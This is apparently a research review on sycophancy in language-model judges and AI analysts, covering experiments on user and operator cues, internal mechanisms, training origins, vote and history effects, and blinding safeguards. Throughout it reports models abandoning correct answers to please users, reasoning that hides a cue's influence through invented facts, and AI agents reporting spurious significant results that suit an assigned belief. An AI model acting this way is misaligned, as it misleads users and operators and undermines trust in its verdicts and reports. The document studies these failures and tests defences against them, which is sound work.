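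To test whether models were trying to please the user, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions. Separate checks showed that the models understood who would see their answers and could use that information when it mattered. However, the researchers also told the models in both conditions that their score depended only on factual correctness, which removes much of the reason to please anyone. The result may therefore not apply when an operator expresses a hope and then reads the verdicts.

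A model that resists users' suggestions can also reject useful corrections. In another comparison, half the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and the added sentence endorsed the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus looks far less sycophantic, but it rejected most suggestions from both, including some that would have corrected its mistakes. An operator who chose it for its resistance to hints might get a judge that is hard to correct.

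Shapira and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each, they identified 1,000 weights (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that seemed to support sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities. They also followed experts, textbooks and tools less often, even when those sources were right.

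When the researchers selected 1,000 weights using only examples with reliable sources, about a third matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and useful updating seem to rely on only some of the same weights.

The researchers report that zeroing the weights reduced sycophancy across a set of new kinds of pressure that included bare wishes, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong answer. A model may therefore process a wish much as it processes information, which would be an unreasonable form of updating.

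*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measured how a user's opinion affects a model's probability estimates instead of its final answers. Models were asked how likely an outcome was, such as a particular end to a negotiation. The prompt contained no opinion, a named third party's opinion that the outcome would happen, or the same opinion from the user. If the two opinions are equally informative, any extra shift caused by the user's is sycophancy.

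| Model | Shift from a third party's opinion (log odds) | Further shift when the opinion is the user's (log odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

With natural logarithms, a log-odds shift of 1.16 takes a model from 50% to 76%, and a shift of 0.08 takes it from 50% to 52%. The two smallest models responded almost entirely to the user's opinion, as learned agreement predicts. GPT-4o-mini responded mostly to the presence of an opinion, whoever held it, which looks more like updating on evidence. These results don't fully separate the two explanations because, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge, mentioning only one third party's opinion may hint at what the user thinks.

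BASIL also compares each answer with the probability that Bayes' rule implies from the model's own estimates. By this measure, a user's opinion generally increased the error when a model had already moved too far and reduced it when the model had moved too little. This is largely a mathematical consequence of studying cases where the opinion had pushed the answer upwards. The Bayesian calculation also leaves out the user's opinion as evidence, so the measure can count a sensible response to a well-informed user as an error.

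### Where agreement comes from in training

Researchers usually attribute learned agreement to human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises the argument that people sometimes prefer agreeable answers to correct ones, and that training amplifies any existing link between agreement and reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that some sycophantic behaviours grow stronger after RLHF.

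*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) challenged this account with a study of three small open models. The researchers tested the versions of each model that its developers had saved after each main stage of training. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference training follows.

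| Sycophancy score (%) | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer: SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Gives up a correct answer: OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Gives up a correct answer: Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion: SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion: OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
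| Agrees with the user's opinion: Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image: SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image: OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Protects the user's self-image: Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly develops by the end of instruction tuning, when every model had at least 85% of its final score.

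That percentage is too high for the opinion test, because a model that ignored the user would still score about 50%. Measured from that baseline, OLMo 3 had acquired 68% of its final tendency by the end of instruction tuning, not 85%. Its largest later increase, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can verify. Human approval is therefore unlikely to have caused that increase directly.

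In the test closest to a judge's work, a user challenges a correct answer. The base models gave in most often on this test, though no one had yet rewarded them for pleasing people. They may have learned from ordinary text that speakers tend to agree, or they may have had little confidence in the right answer.

Human preferences could still have influenced the model indirectly. Developers often generate instruction-tuning data with frontier models that have had preference training, so a new model could learn agreement by imitating them. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred responses in the training data activated an internal signal of sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones, as the older account predicts. The study therefore weakens the claim that preference training is the main direct cause, but it can't rule out an indirect influence. Its tests also don't separate agreement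 with users from reward-seeking.

### Signs of an override inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer ranks highest at each layer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters each exam questions with remarks endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the wrong answer 64% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the remark appeared to make little difference to processing in the early layers, but processing with and without it diverged at around layers 16 to 19 of 32.

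When the prompt included the user's opinion, Llama never developed a strong preference for the right answer. The opinion therefore seems to have kept Llama from reaching the correct conclusion, rather than replacing one it had already reached. This differs slightly from the researchers' description of the effect as an override of learned knowledge.

Wang and colleagues also copied internal activity from a run without the remark into a run with it, which reduced agreement. Copying in the other direction induced agreement. They copied activity in Llama's last layer, where the answer is almost complete, so the experiment confirms that late activity determines the answer but does not show where the agreement began.

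*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) offers stronger evidence that a model registers the user's error. The study examined attention heads, which carry information between parts of a text, in 12 open models. Many of the heads that responded most to whether a statement was true were also among those that responded most to whether a user's opinion was right, with a median overlap of 67%.

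Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements barely changed (69% and 70%). The heads therefore seem to help the model resist agreeing with a mistaken user. Accuracy was also unchanged in Qwen3 8B, but this is less informative because the model scored 50% before and after, no better than guessing on true-or-false statements.

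Training can apparently change how a model uses this signal without removing it. When Meta updated Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3, agreement fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

Pandey concludes that the models detect the error and agree anyway. This supports an override rather than simple ignorance as the explanation, but the models could still be updating their judgments based on the reviewer's claim. A judge that sensibly deferred to a more reliable reviewer would also contain a signal that the claim conflicted with its own knowledge.

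The finding may not extend to matters of taste either. When users expressed opinions with no correct answer, some of the same heads were involved but carried an unrelated signal. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B represented agreement on facts and agreement on opinions more similarly, while Llama 3.1 8B represented them more distinctly. An explanation of one model's verdicts on facts may therefore not hold for another model or for a model that judges essays.

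Conformity may also have several internal forms that produce similar replies. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, July 2026) had Gemma 2 play personas that agreed out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, using 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the replies identified the type of agreement 57.8% of the time, while one given the model's internal activity was always right from layer 14 onwards.

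The classifier may have achieved its perfect score by detecting the instructions, which differed for each persona. When situations alone produced the modes, without personas, a classifier separated them 96.7% of the time, but it may have been detecting the kind of situation. Removing the internal patterns associated with each mode changed the model's behaviour by less than 7%, so the patterns may accompany agreement without being necessary for it. All three modes are also social, so the experiment can't show whether reasonable updating looks different inside the model.

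### What written reasoning changes

Asking a model to reason before it answers could help it check a cue against the evidence, or help it justify following the cue. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found signs of both. They tested six models with a wrong answer suggested by the user or by a Stanford professor. The table shows how often the models adopted the suggestion on questions they had first answered correctly.

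| Model | User, direct answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

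Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of six models, all now old, and increased it in the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an operator can't assume that reasoning will help. The o3-mini comparison is hard to interpret because that model reasons privately even when a prompt asks for a direct answer.

In 23 of 24 comparisons, models were more likely to adopt the suggestion when their first answer had been wrong. This would happen if models update reasonably and are less sure of their wrong answers, and Brown and colleagues' judges showed the same pattern. But it would also happen if models tend to agree out of habit and do so less when they know the answer.

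The professor's greater influence also supports updating, but it conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that claims of expertise made little difference. They also found that models agreed more with "I believe" than with "they believe". Both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B, but with different wording and questions. We can't tell which difference matters, but neither result is a stable fact about how the model responds to experts.

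When models reasoned before answering and still followed the cue, their reasoning often hid its influence. On factual questions, the reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and then switched abruptly to the suggested one. Less often, a calculation error or an invented fact led to the suggested answer, although some of these may have been ordinary mistakes. On subjective questions, the models tended to list only the advantages of the suggested option. The cue had little effect on the length, vocabulary or grammar of the reasoning, so those features would not help a reviewer find the affected verdicts.

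When a language model abruptly switches answers at the end of its reasoning, the switch looks like a late override. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) builds on this idea with a mathematical model in which sycophancy occurs only in the final answer. It also gives examples where the reasoning supports one answer and the language model then returns the opposite.

Other experiments suggest that pressure can change the reasoning itself. Feng and colleagues tracked the internal preferences of three open models and found that a leaning towards the suggested answer could grow or fade during reasoning. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning that models had written under pressure with reasoning the same models had written without it. On maths problems with figures, 79.2% of the sycophantic answers became correct again. This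 is unsurprising, since the restored reasoning was correct. The other fifth stayed wrong despite the correct reasoning, which fits a late override better than a change in the reasoning.

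## Repeated classification: how a small shift adds up and how to detect it

A cue can shift a judge's verdicts too little to notice on one item but enough to matter a great deal over a large batch. Suppose the marketplace runs its judge twice on 10,000 listings, and 5% of the verdicts change by chance, equally often in each direction. Most of these changes cancel, so the two totals typically differ by about 22 flags. A remark in the instructions that lowers the flagging rate by 3 percentage points removes about 300 flags, because it pushes verdicts in the same direction throughout the batch.

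Over N items:

typical change from chance = √(N × share of verdicts that change by chance)

change from the cue = N × verdict shift

In a batch of 100 listings, the same remark would remove three flags, while chance would typically change the total by about two. An employee who spot-checks 100 listings would therefore probably miss an effect that changes the quarterly violation count by hundreds.

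### How voting changes the shift

Operators often call a judge several times on each item and take the majority verdict. This reduces random variation, but it can enlarge the effect of a cue. In each row below, a cue lowers the chance of a flag on a single call by 15 percentage points.

| Listing | Chance of a flag on one call | Chance that a majority of five calls flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Probable violation | 90% falls to 75% | 99% falls to 90% |
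| Close case | 60% falls to 45% | 68% falls to 41% |
| Probably compliant | 30% falls to 15% | 16% falls to 3% |

Voting nearly doubles the shift in the close case because the cue moves the chance of a flag from one side of 50% to the other. With 101 votes, the chance would fall from about 98% to 16%. For a small shift, a vote of five multiplies the effect by:

30p²(1 − p)²

Here p is the chance of a flag on one call. The result is 1.9 when p is 50%, and it exceeds 1 whenever p is between about 24% and 76%.

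Few items may fall in that range. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes from Qwen3 judges, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. A judge with such high correlations returns nearly the same verdict on most items, so voting does little good or harm. Judges from different developers also made correlated errors when they shared a prompt. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed the panel because the weaker judges' votes were largely redundant. A cue in a shared prompt would give the judges another shared source of error.

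Cues also seem to have the most effect on close items. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, measured this by asking six current models the same questions 100 times each, always in a new session. The models chose a word to complete a sentence, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked a particular word. If the model sometimes chose that word without the cue, the word's share of the answers rose by an average of 22 percentage points with one participant and 49 points with ten. If the word was far in meaning from the model's usual answer, its share did not rise.

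The participants always endorsed whichever of two words the model had picked less often when answering alone, so regression to the mean could have inflated the measured shift by up to about 4 points. The cue also described other people's answers rather than an operator's preferred answer. But if judges behave similarly, voting enlarges the shift most on the items that cues already influence most.

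An operator who wants to reduce noise can record the share of calls that flagged an item, such as three out of five, instead of the majority verdict. These shares show which items are borderline, and averaging them leaves the size of the shift unchanged.

### Fresh calls and running conversations

In a fresh call, the judge receives one item and nothing from earlier requests. Some operators instead send many items through one conversation because it costs less. The judge's context then includes its previous verdicts and any corrections or praise from the operator. If the operator complains about wrong flags but never about missed violations, the judge could infer which answer the operator prefers without being told.

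Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, compared fresh calls with running conversations in 84,088 calls to 12 models. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Before each test item, they saw either nothing or 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, of which 90%, 50% or 10% were "no". A model's most common answer after seeing earlier verdicts differed from its answer in a fresh call in 15.3% of comparisons overall, 29% for code and 6% for meals. The study had no second run of fresh calls to measure how often answers change by chance. But verdicts were seriously divided at baseline in only about 6% of comparisons, so chance probably explains just a few percentage points of the 15.3%.

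The direction of the effect is less certain. Temkit concludes that mostly negative histories shift verdicts towards "no" and that mostly positive histories shift them, more weakly, towards "yes". But the study defines its score as the change in how often a judge gives the answer that the history favours. This score was −11 points after mostly negative histories and +5 after mostly positive ones, which would mean that judges answered "yes" more often after both.

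A follow-up on code review supports that alternative reading. Two small models began with a 13% to 14% probability of answering "yes", and the probability rose after every history tested. After balanced histories, the same models scored −30 and −45 points on the same code. The probability of "yes" started too low to fall that far, although Temkit interprets the scores as shifts towards "no". The safer conclusion is that earlier verdicts changed later ones, possibly by making these judges more lenient.

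Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as 50. In another test, the history consisted of the judges' own answers, and "no" became steadily more common over the conversation. However, the items were ordered from clearly good to clearly bad, so a judge that saw no earlier answers would have shown the same trend.

Temkit's histories also can't separate the effect of earlier labels from that of earlier items, because a mostly negative history contained mostly bad items. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the two independently in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They wrote 65 refund, warranty and claims requests under nine public policies, choosing requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They gave the model each request along with three past cases nearly identical to it.

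One guest asked Airbnb for a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the request in three of six attempts when the prompt included no past cases. It never approved the request when the prompt included three weaker claims labelled as denied, and always approved it when those same claims were labelled as approved.

| Change in approvals (percentage points) | Past cases labelled "approve" instead of "deny" | Unlabelled past cases that deserved approval instead of denial |
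|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39 | −24 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28 | −22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23 | −20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11 | −27 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4 | −13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3 | −27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 | −19 |

The label effects for Terra, Sol and Opus are too small to distinguish from zero. In a second set of past cases, Sol moved away from the labels by 8 points. But the facts of the past cases affected all seven models, in the opposite direction from the labels. For example, having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to a rental with no running water. The same kind of contrast could explain why Temkit's judges became more lenient after seeing a series of bad items.

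A past decision can show how a company interprets a vague rule, so following it isn't necessarily a mistake. But a judge can also treat an earlier bias as if it were policy. When all three past labels matched the human reviewers' agreed verdict, DeepSeek's agreement with the reviewers rose by 21 percentage points. When the labels contradicted that verdict, agreement fell by 19 points. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced the label effect from 39 points to 22.

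The effect of earlier labels depends heavily on how similar the past cases are to the current request. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, DeepSeek's label effect was only 6 points and not clearly different from zero. A judge working through a varied batch may therefore be influenced less by earlier labels than one whose software looks up the most similar past decisions. When Yao and colleagues used a keyword search to choose the past cases, reversing all the stored labels moved DeepSeek's decisions 25 points towards the reversed labels. Using a fresh call for each case therefore offers little protection if the software adds earlier verdicts to the prompt.

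### Repeated pressure

In most research on longer conversations, a user repeatedly challenges the same answer. *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models this way, all of them now old. On questions with ten options, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 29% to 34% after one challenge, depending on its wording, to 4% to 9% after seven. Guessing would give 10%, so the pressure did more than confuse the model.

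Newer work uses longer conversations and stronger models. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put reasoning models under pressure for eight turns. Among those that reasoned well, the most common failure was to keep reasoning correctly but switch to a wrong final answer, which resembles a late override. *SPINE* (2026) applied pressure for up to 25 turns and adapted each challenge to the model's last reply.

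These experiments differ from a labelling batch, where every item is new and the operator may comment on only a few verdicts. No study appears to test whether a judge infers which answer an operator prefers from a long run of labels, corrections or praise. The nearest evidence is from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), which found that models can generally uncover a user's unstated preferences through conversation, though their success varied with the task. But those models were supposed to discover the preferences, while a judge's job is to apply a rule.

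A direct test would give two copies of a judge the same listings in separate conversations. The operator would correct only wrong flags in one conversation and only missed violations in the other. Every correction would be accurate, so any difference in how the two copies then judged new listings would come from the operator's choice of which errors to mention. A third copy given both kinds of correction could show which way each one-sided set had moved the verdicts.

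### Choosing the labels that look best

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much an operator could achieve by trying several models and prompts and keeping one set of labels, even if the judges respond to no cue. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as classifying the ideology of party manifestos, with 18 models and five to seven reasonable prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

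They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. One hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each combination of model and prompt, they checked whether the model's labels led to the same conclusion as human labels. A conclusion was wrong if the model's labels showed a difference that the human labels did not, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

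Without deliberate selection, the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. By the same measure, random labels would lead to wrong conclusions about 53% of the time, so the smallest models were hardly better than chance. Errors were most common when the result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, where changing a few labels can reverse the conclusion.

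In one task, labels that were 93% accurate still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. This can happen when a judge's mistakes are rare overall but concentrated in one of the groups that a researcher wants to compare.

An operator who wanted a particular answer could nearly always find it:

| Desired result | Share of hypotheses for which at least one combination of model and prompt produced it |
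|---|---|
| A significant difference where human labels show none | 94.4% |
| No significant difference where human labels show one | 98.1% |
| A significant difference in the wrong direction | 68.3% |

These figures include very small models that a careful reviewer might reject. With only the seven best models, an operator could still invent a difference for 69.7% of hypotheses and hide one for 68.1%. Because each set of labels comes from a plausible model and prompt, a reader who sees only the chosen set can't tell that the operator selected it.

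Testing the chosen judge for susceptibility to cues would not reveal this bias, because it comes from the operator's choice. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them. They also found that using just 100 human labels produced false differences only about 10% of the time, although a sample that small will miss many real ones.

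### Replaying an agent's choice of analysis

*Inference After Coding Agents* proposes a way to detect and correct an AI analyst's own selection of favourable results. It relies on the fact that a researcher can restart an agent with no memory of its earlier work. The method has four steps:

1. Save the code for the analysis the agent reported, along with its p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect.
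2. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the saved code on each one. Separate the subsamples where the p-value is at least as small as the original from those where it is larger.
3. Restart the agent on subsamples from both groups, using the original prompt, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.
4. Use the two rates to correct the original p-value.

An agent that picks its analysis without regard to the result should choose it equally often in both groups. If it chooses the analysis more often where the p-value is small, the reported p-value overstates the evidence. Let u be the reported p-value, a₁ the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis again on favourable subsamples, and a₀ the rate on the others. Then:

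corrected p-value = u × a₁ / [u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀]

When the two rates are equal, this formula returns the original p-value. In one application, an agent used data from a well-known study of fast-food restaurants to estimate how a higher minimum wage affected employment, and reported a p-value of 0.025. When restarted, it chose the same analysis for 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, which raised the p-value to 0.043.

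The correction worked well on data with no real effects. When asked for a compelling finding, GPT-6 Luna reported a significant result for 97 of 99 simulated datasets. After correction, about 5% remained significant, as expected from a valid test. On real data from three economics studies, with the treatment replaced by one that could have no effect, the correction reduced the share of significant results from 97% to 6%.

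The corrected test also misses some real effects. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time and the corrected test 49% of the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. The method also requires many restarts, 3,000 in the minimum-wage example. If an agent rarely chooses the same analysis twice, there may be too little information to estimate a correction.

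The method has two limits that matter especially when a client hopes for a particular result. It assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt before seeing the data, so it can't correct for an operator who tries several prompts and keeps the best answer. It also detects only choices that depend on how the results look. If a client's hope leads an agent to leave out the same inconvenient group of sellers whatever the data show, the agent would choose that analysis equally often in both groups of subsamples, and the p-value would not change.

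### A check for a working judge

A judge that labels one item at a time is easier to test. The marketplace can run listings whose correct labels it already knows through five versions, or arms, of its usual instructions.

| Arm | Sentence added to the instructions | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | None | The uncued baseline |
| Re-run | None | How many verdicts change by chance |
| Placebo cue | "We are saving these results in a new folder this quarter." | The effect of adding any sentence |
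| Cue towards passing | "We are hoping to see very few violations this quarter." | The shift towards leniency |
| Cue towards flagging | "We are hoping to catch a lot of violations this quarter." | The shift towards severity |

Each verdict should come from a fresh call to the same version of the model, with the same settings. Running the arms over the same period, in random order, prevents a model update from being mistaken for an effect of the cue. The main comparison is between each cue and the placebo.

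The marketplace can use the known labels to tell harmful flips from helpful ones. It should subtract the harmful flip rate in the re-run from the rate under each cue to allow for chance. It can also use the labels to calculate sensitivity and criterion, but this requires enough violations. If only 78 of 780 listings break the rules, an estimated hit rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The marketplace can include extra violations in the test and then weight the results to match its usual mix of listings.

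If the marketplace normally sends listings through one long conversation, it should run the check the same way. Otherwise the check will measure how the judge behaves in fresh calls rather than in normal use.

### Using both cues to bound the effect

The usual instructions may contain unnoticed hints, so even the arm with no added cue may be biased. The two cued arms can bound that bias. Economists devised this approach for human participants, and de Quidt and colleagues consider it effective when some doubt about demand effects remains despite good design.

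Suppose the judge flags 17% of listings under the usual instructions, 14% with the cue towards passing and 22% with the cue towards flagging. If the assumptions hold, it would flag between 14% and 22% with no hints, give or take sampling error. The true share of violations could still fall outside this range, since the judge can also make mistakes for other reasons.

The same approach can test a comparison. Suppose the two cues give flag rates of 18% and 27% for new sellers, and 12% and 17% for established ones. The difference between the groups could then be as small as 18 − 17 = 1 percentage point or as large as 27 − 12 = 15 percentage points. The finding that the judge flags new sellers more often would still hold, but the size of the difference would be very uncertain.

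As with people, the bounds hold only if the added cues are at least as strong as any hidden hint and the judge doesn't move against them. GPT-5.2 moved against such cues in one code audit. If the cue towards passing increases the number of flags, the bounds are invalid. A direct order to flag everything would satisfy both assumptions but give a useless upper bound of 100%. A sensible choice is the strongest hint that a colleague might plausibly write.

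### The paired test and the number of items

Because each listing appears in every arm, the marketplace can compare verdicts listing by listing. Let b be the number of listings that change from pass to flag when the cue replaces the placebo, and c the number that change from flag to pass:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the cue towards passing changes 70 of 780 verdicts, 47 from flag to pass and 23 from pass to flag. The shift in the flag rate is −3.1 percentage points and z is −2.87. Chance alone would produce a z at least this far from zero about 0.4% of the time.

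When few verdicts change, an exact calculation is better. If nine verdicts change, the probability that all nine go the same way by chance is 2 × (½)⁹, or about 0.004.

The number of listings needed depends on the smallest shift worth detecting, s, and the share of verdicts that change in either direction, d. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift:

N = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − s²)]² / s²

| Verdicts that change | Net shift | Listings needed |
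|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | 430 |
| 9% | 3 points | 780 |
| 20% | 3 points | 1,740 |
| 9% | 2 points | 1,760 |
| 9% | 5 points | 280 |

Five arms of 780 listings require 3,900 calls. If the marketplace compared separate batches of listings instead, it would need about 2,280 listings per batch to detect a fall in the flag rate from 17% to 14%. A pilot with 100 listings can give a rough value for d, and a noisy judge will require a larger test.

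Even with 780 listings, the test will miss one in five real shifts of 3 points. A result that isn't significant should therefore be reported with its margin of error, about 2 points here. A measured shift of −1 point would be compatible with no effect or with a loss of 3 flags per 100 listings.

N must be the number of separate listings, not the number of calls to the judge. Calling the judge ten times on each of 78 listings reduces the noise for those listings but reveals little about how the judge would treat other listings. Temkit had 8,387 measurements from 63 items, and estimates that they carried about as much information as 870 independent ones. Counting near-identical listings from one seller as separate also overstates N.

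The marketplace should repeat the check whenever it changes the model. *Inference After Coding Agents* reran the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues, which gave AI analysts opposing beliefs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with the anti-immigration belief and 9 of 19 with the pro-immigration belief reported significant results that supported their belief. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agents did. But Luna also found something significant in 97 of 99 datasets with no real effects, so a model that resists one kind of pressure still needs testing for others.

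## Trials of safeguards: blinding, instructions and separate checking

Testing a judge with opposing cues can show that a hint affects its verdicts, but not how to prevent this. Forensic laboratories and clinical trials mostly keep the hint from the person who makes the judgment, rather than rely on that person to ignore it. Ignoring it is hard. People who know how something turned out can't accurately estimate what they would have thought beforehand, an error called hindsight bias. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, cite experiments in which people failed to set their knowledge aside even when researchers instructed or paid them to do so.

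Models have the same difficulty, but an operator can put the question to an identical copy of the model that has never seen the hint, which is impossible with a person.

### Asking a model to ignore what it has read

Christian and Mazor tested Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 on 60 disputes over things like an overhanging tree, a shared kitchen or an inheritance. Each prompt gave both parties' accounts of the same facts, and the user asked the model to choose a side in one word. They swapped which account belonged to the user and which came first, giving 240 prompts. A model that judged each dispute on its merits would support the same party in all four versions.

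They measured support in logits, a scale based on the logarithm of the odds:

logits = ln [P(one side) / P(the other side)]

Zero logits means the model is evenly split, 1 logit means it gives one side a 73% chance, and 5 logits means 99.3%. When an account belonged to the user instead of the other party, support for it rose by an average of 16.1 logits in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. If the models otherwise found the two sides equally convincing, these shifts would favor the user's side, whichever side that was, by odds of about 3,100 to 1 in Qwen and 107 to 1 in GPT-4.1.

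Logits can exaggerate the practical effect, because moving from 99.9% to 99.9999% adds almost 7 logits without changing the verdict. The averages also hide variation. Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority.

The researchers then told the model to ignore the fact that the user was a party to the dispute, to answer as if it didn't know which party was the user, or not to be "sycophantic or biased in my favor just because I'm the one asking". Qwen's shift stayed above 11 logits with each instruction. GPT-4.1's shift fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits with the first two, which was a substantial improvement but still left a clear bias.

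The third instruction made GPT-4.1 favor the other side over the user, with a shift of −5.9 logits. If the sides were otherwise equal, that would mean odds of about 19 to 1 against the user. A model correcting for a bias of unknown size can easily overcorrect, and the right correction for one dispute would be wrong for another.

A second experiment shows why telling a model to forget information is a poor substitute for withholding it. The same models made 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with the person's race and gender either stated or removed. The table shows how far, on average, the models' answers were from those they gave when race and gender were removed.

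| Added request | Qwen2.5 7B (logits) | GPT-4.1 (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown after the full one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every request moved the answers further from the blinded ones. In the last row, the model was given a correct redacted version and told to imagine that it had never seen the original. This removed the statistically significant differences between groups, but the individual answers were still far from the blinded ones. Some of that distance may come from the added wording, since any change to a prompt can shift the answer and each decision had only one blinded version. Adding the same requests to the blinded prompts would show how much.

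In both experiments, the cue stayed in the model's context while it answered. Deleting the cue would prevent it from influencing the answer, while telling the model to disregard the cue works only if the model follows that instruction correctly.

### Consulting a copy that never saw the cue

Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool for prompting a fresh copy of itself, so that the model could leave out the biasing information and find out how it would have decided without it. The models used the tool unreliably. In the disputes, Qwen almost never used it, and GPT-4.1 used it in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the instruction. Both often sent the copy too little information to judge the case.

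Redaction was also incomplete. When GPT-4.1 was told to ignore race and gender in decisions about people and used the tool, it never stated either to the copy, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of its requests. Qwen left them in 78%.

The researchers therefore wrote the redacted prompts themselves, replacing "my side" and "their side" with random letters, such as "Person D's side". They gave these prompts to a copy of the model, then showed the copy's answer to the original model. Qwen adopted the copy's answer in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%, which brought their final answers much closer to the blinded ones.

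Some bias remained because the models accepted the copy's answer more readily when it suited the user. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of answers that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. Qwen's rates were 94% and 89%. (Qwen's overall rate of 85% is lower than both, so it presumably covers a different set of prompts.) If the copy sided with the user half the time, GPT-4.1's final answer would favour the user in about 53.5% of cases:

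½ × 0.83 + ½ × (1 − 0.76) = 0.535

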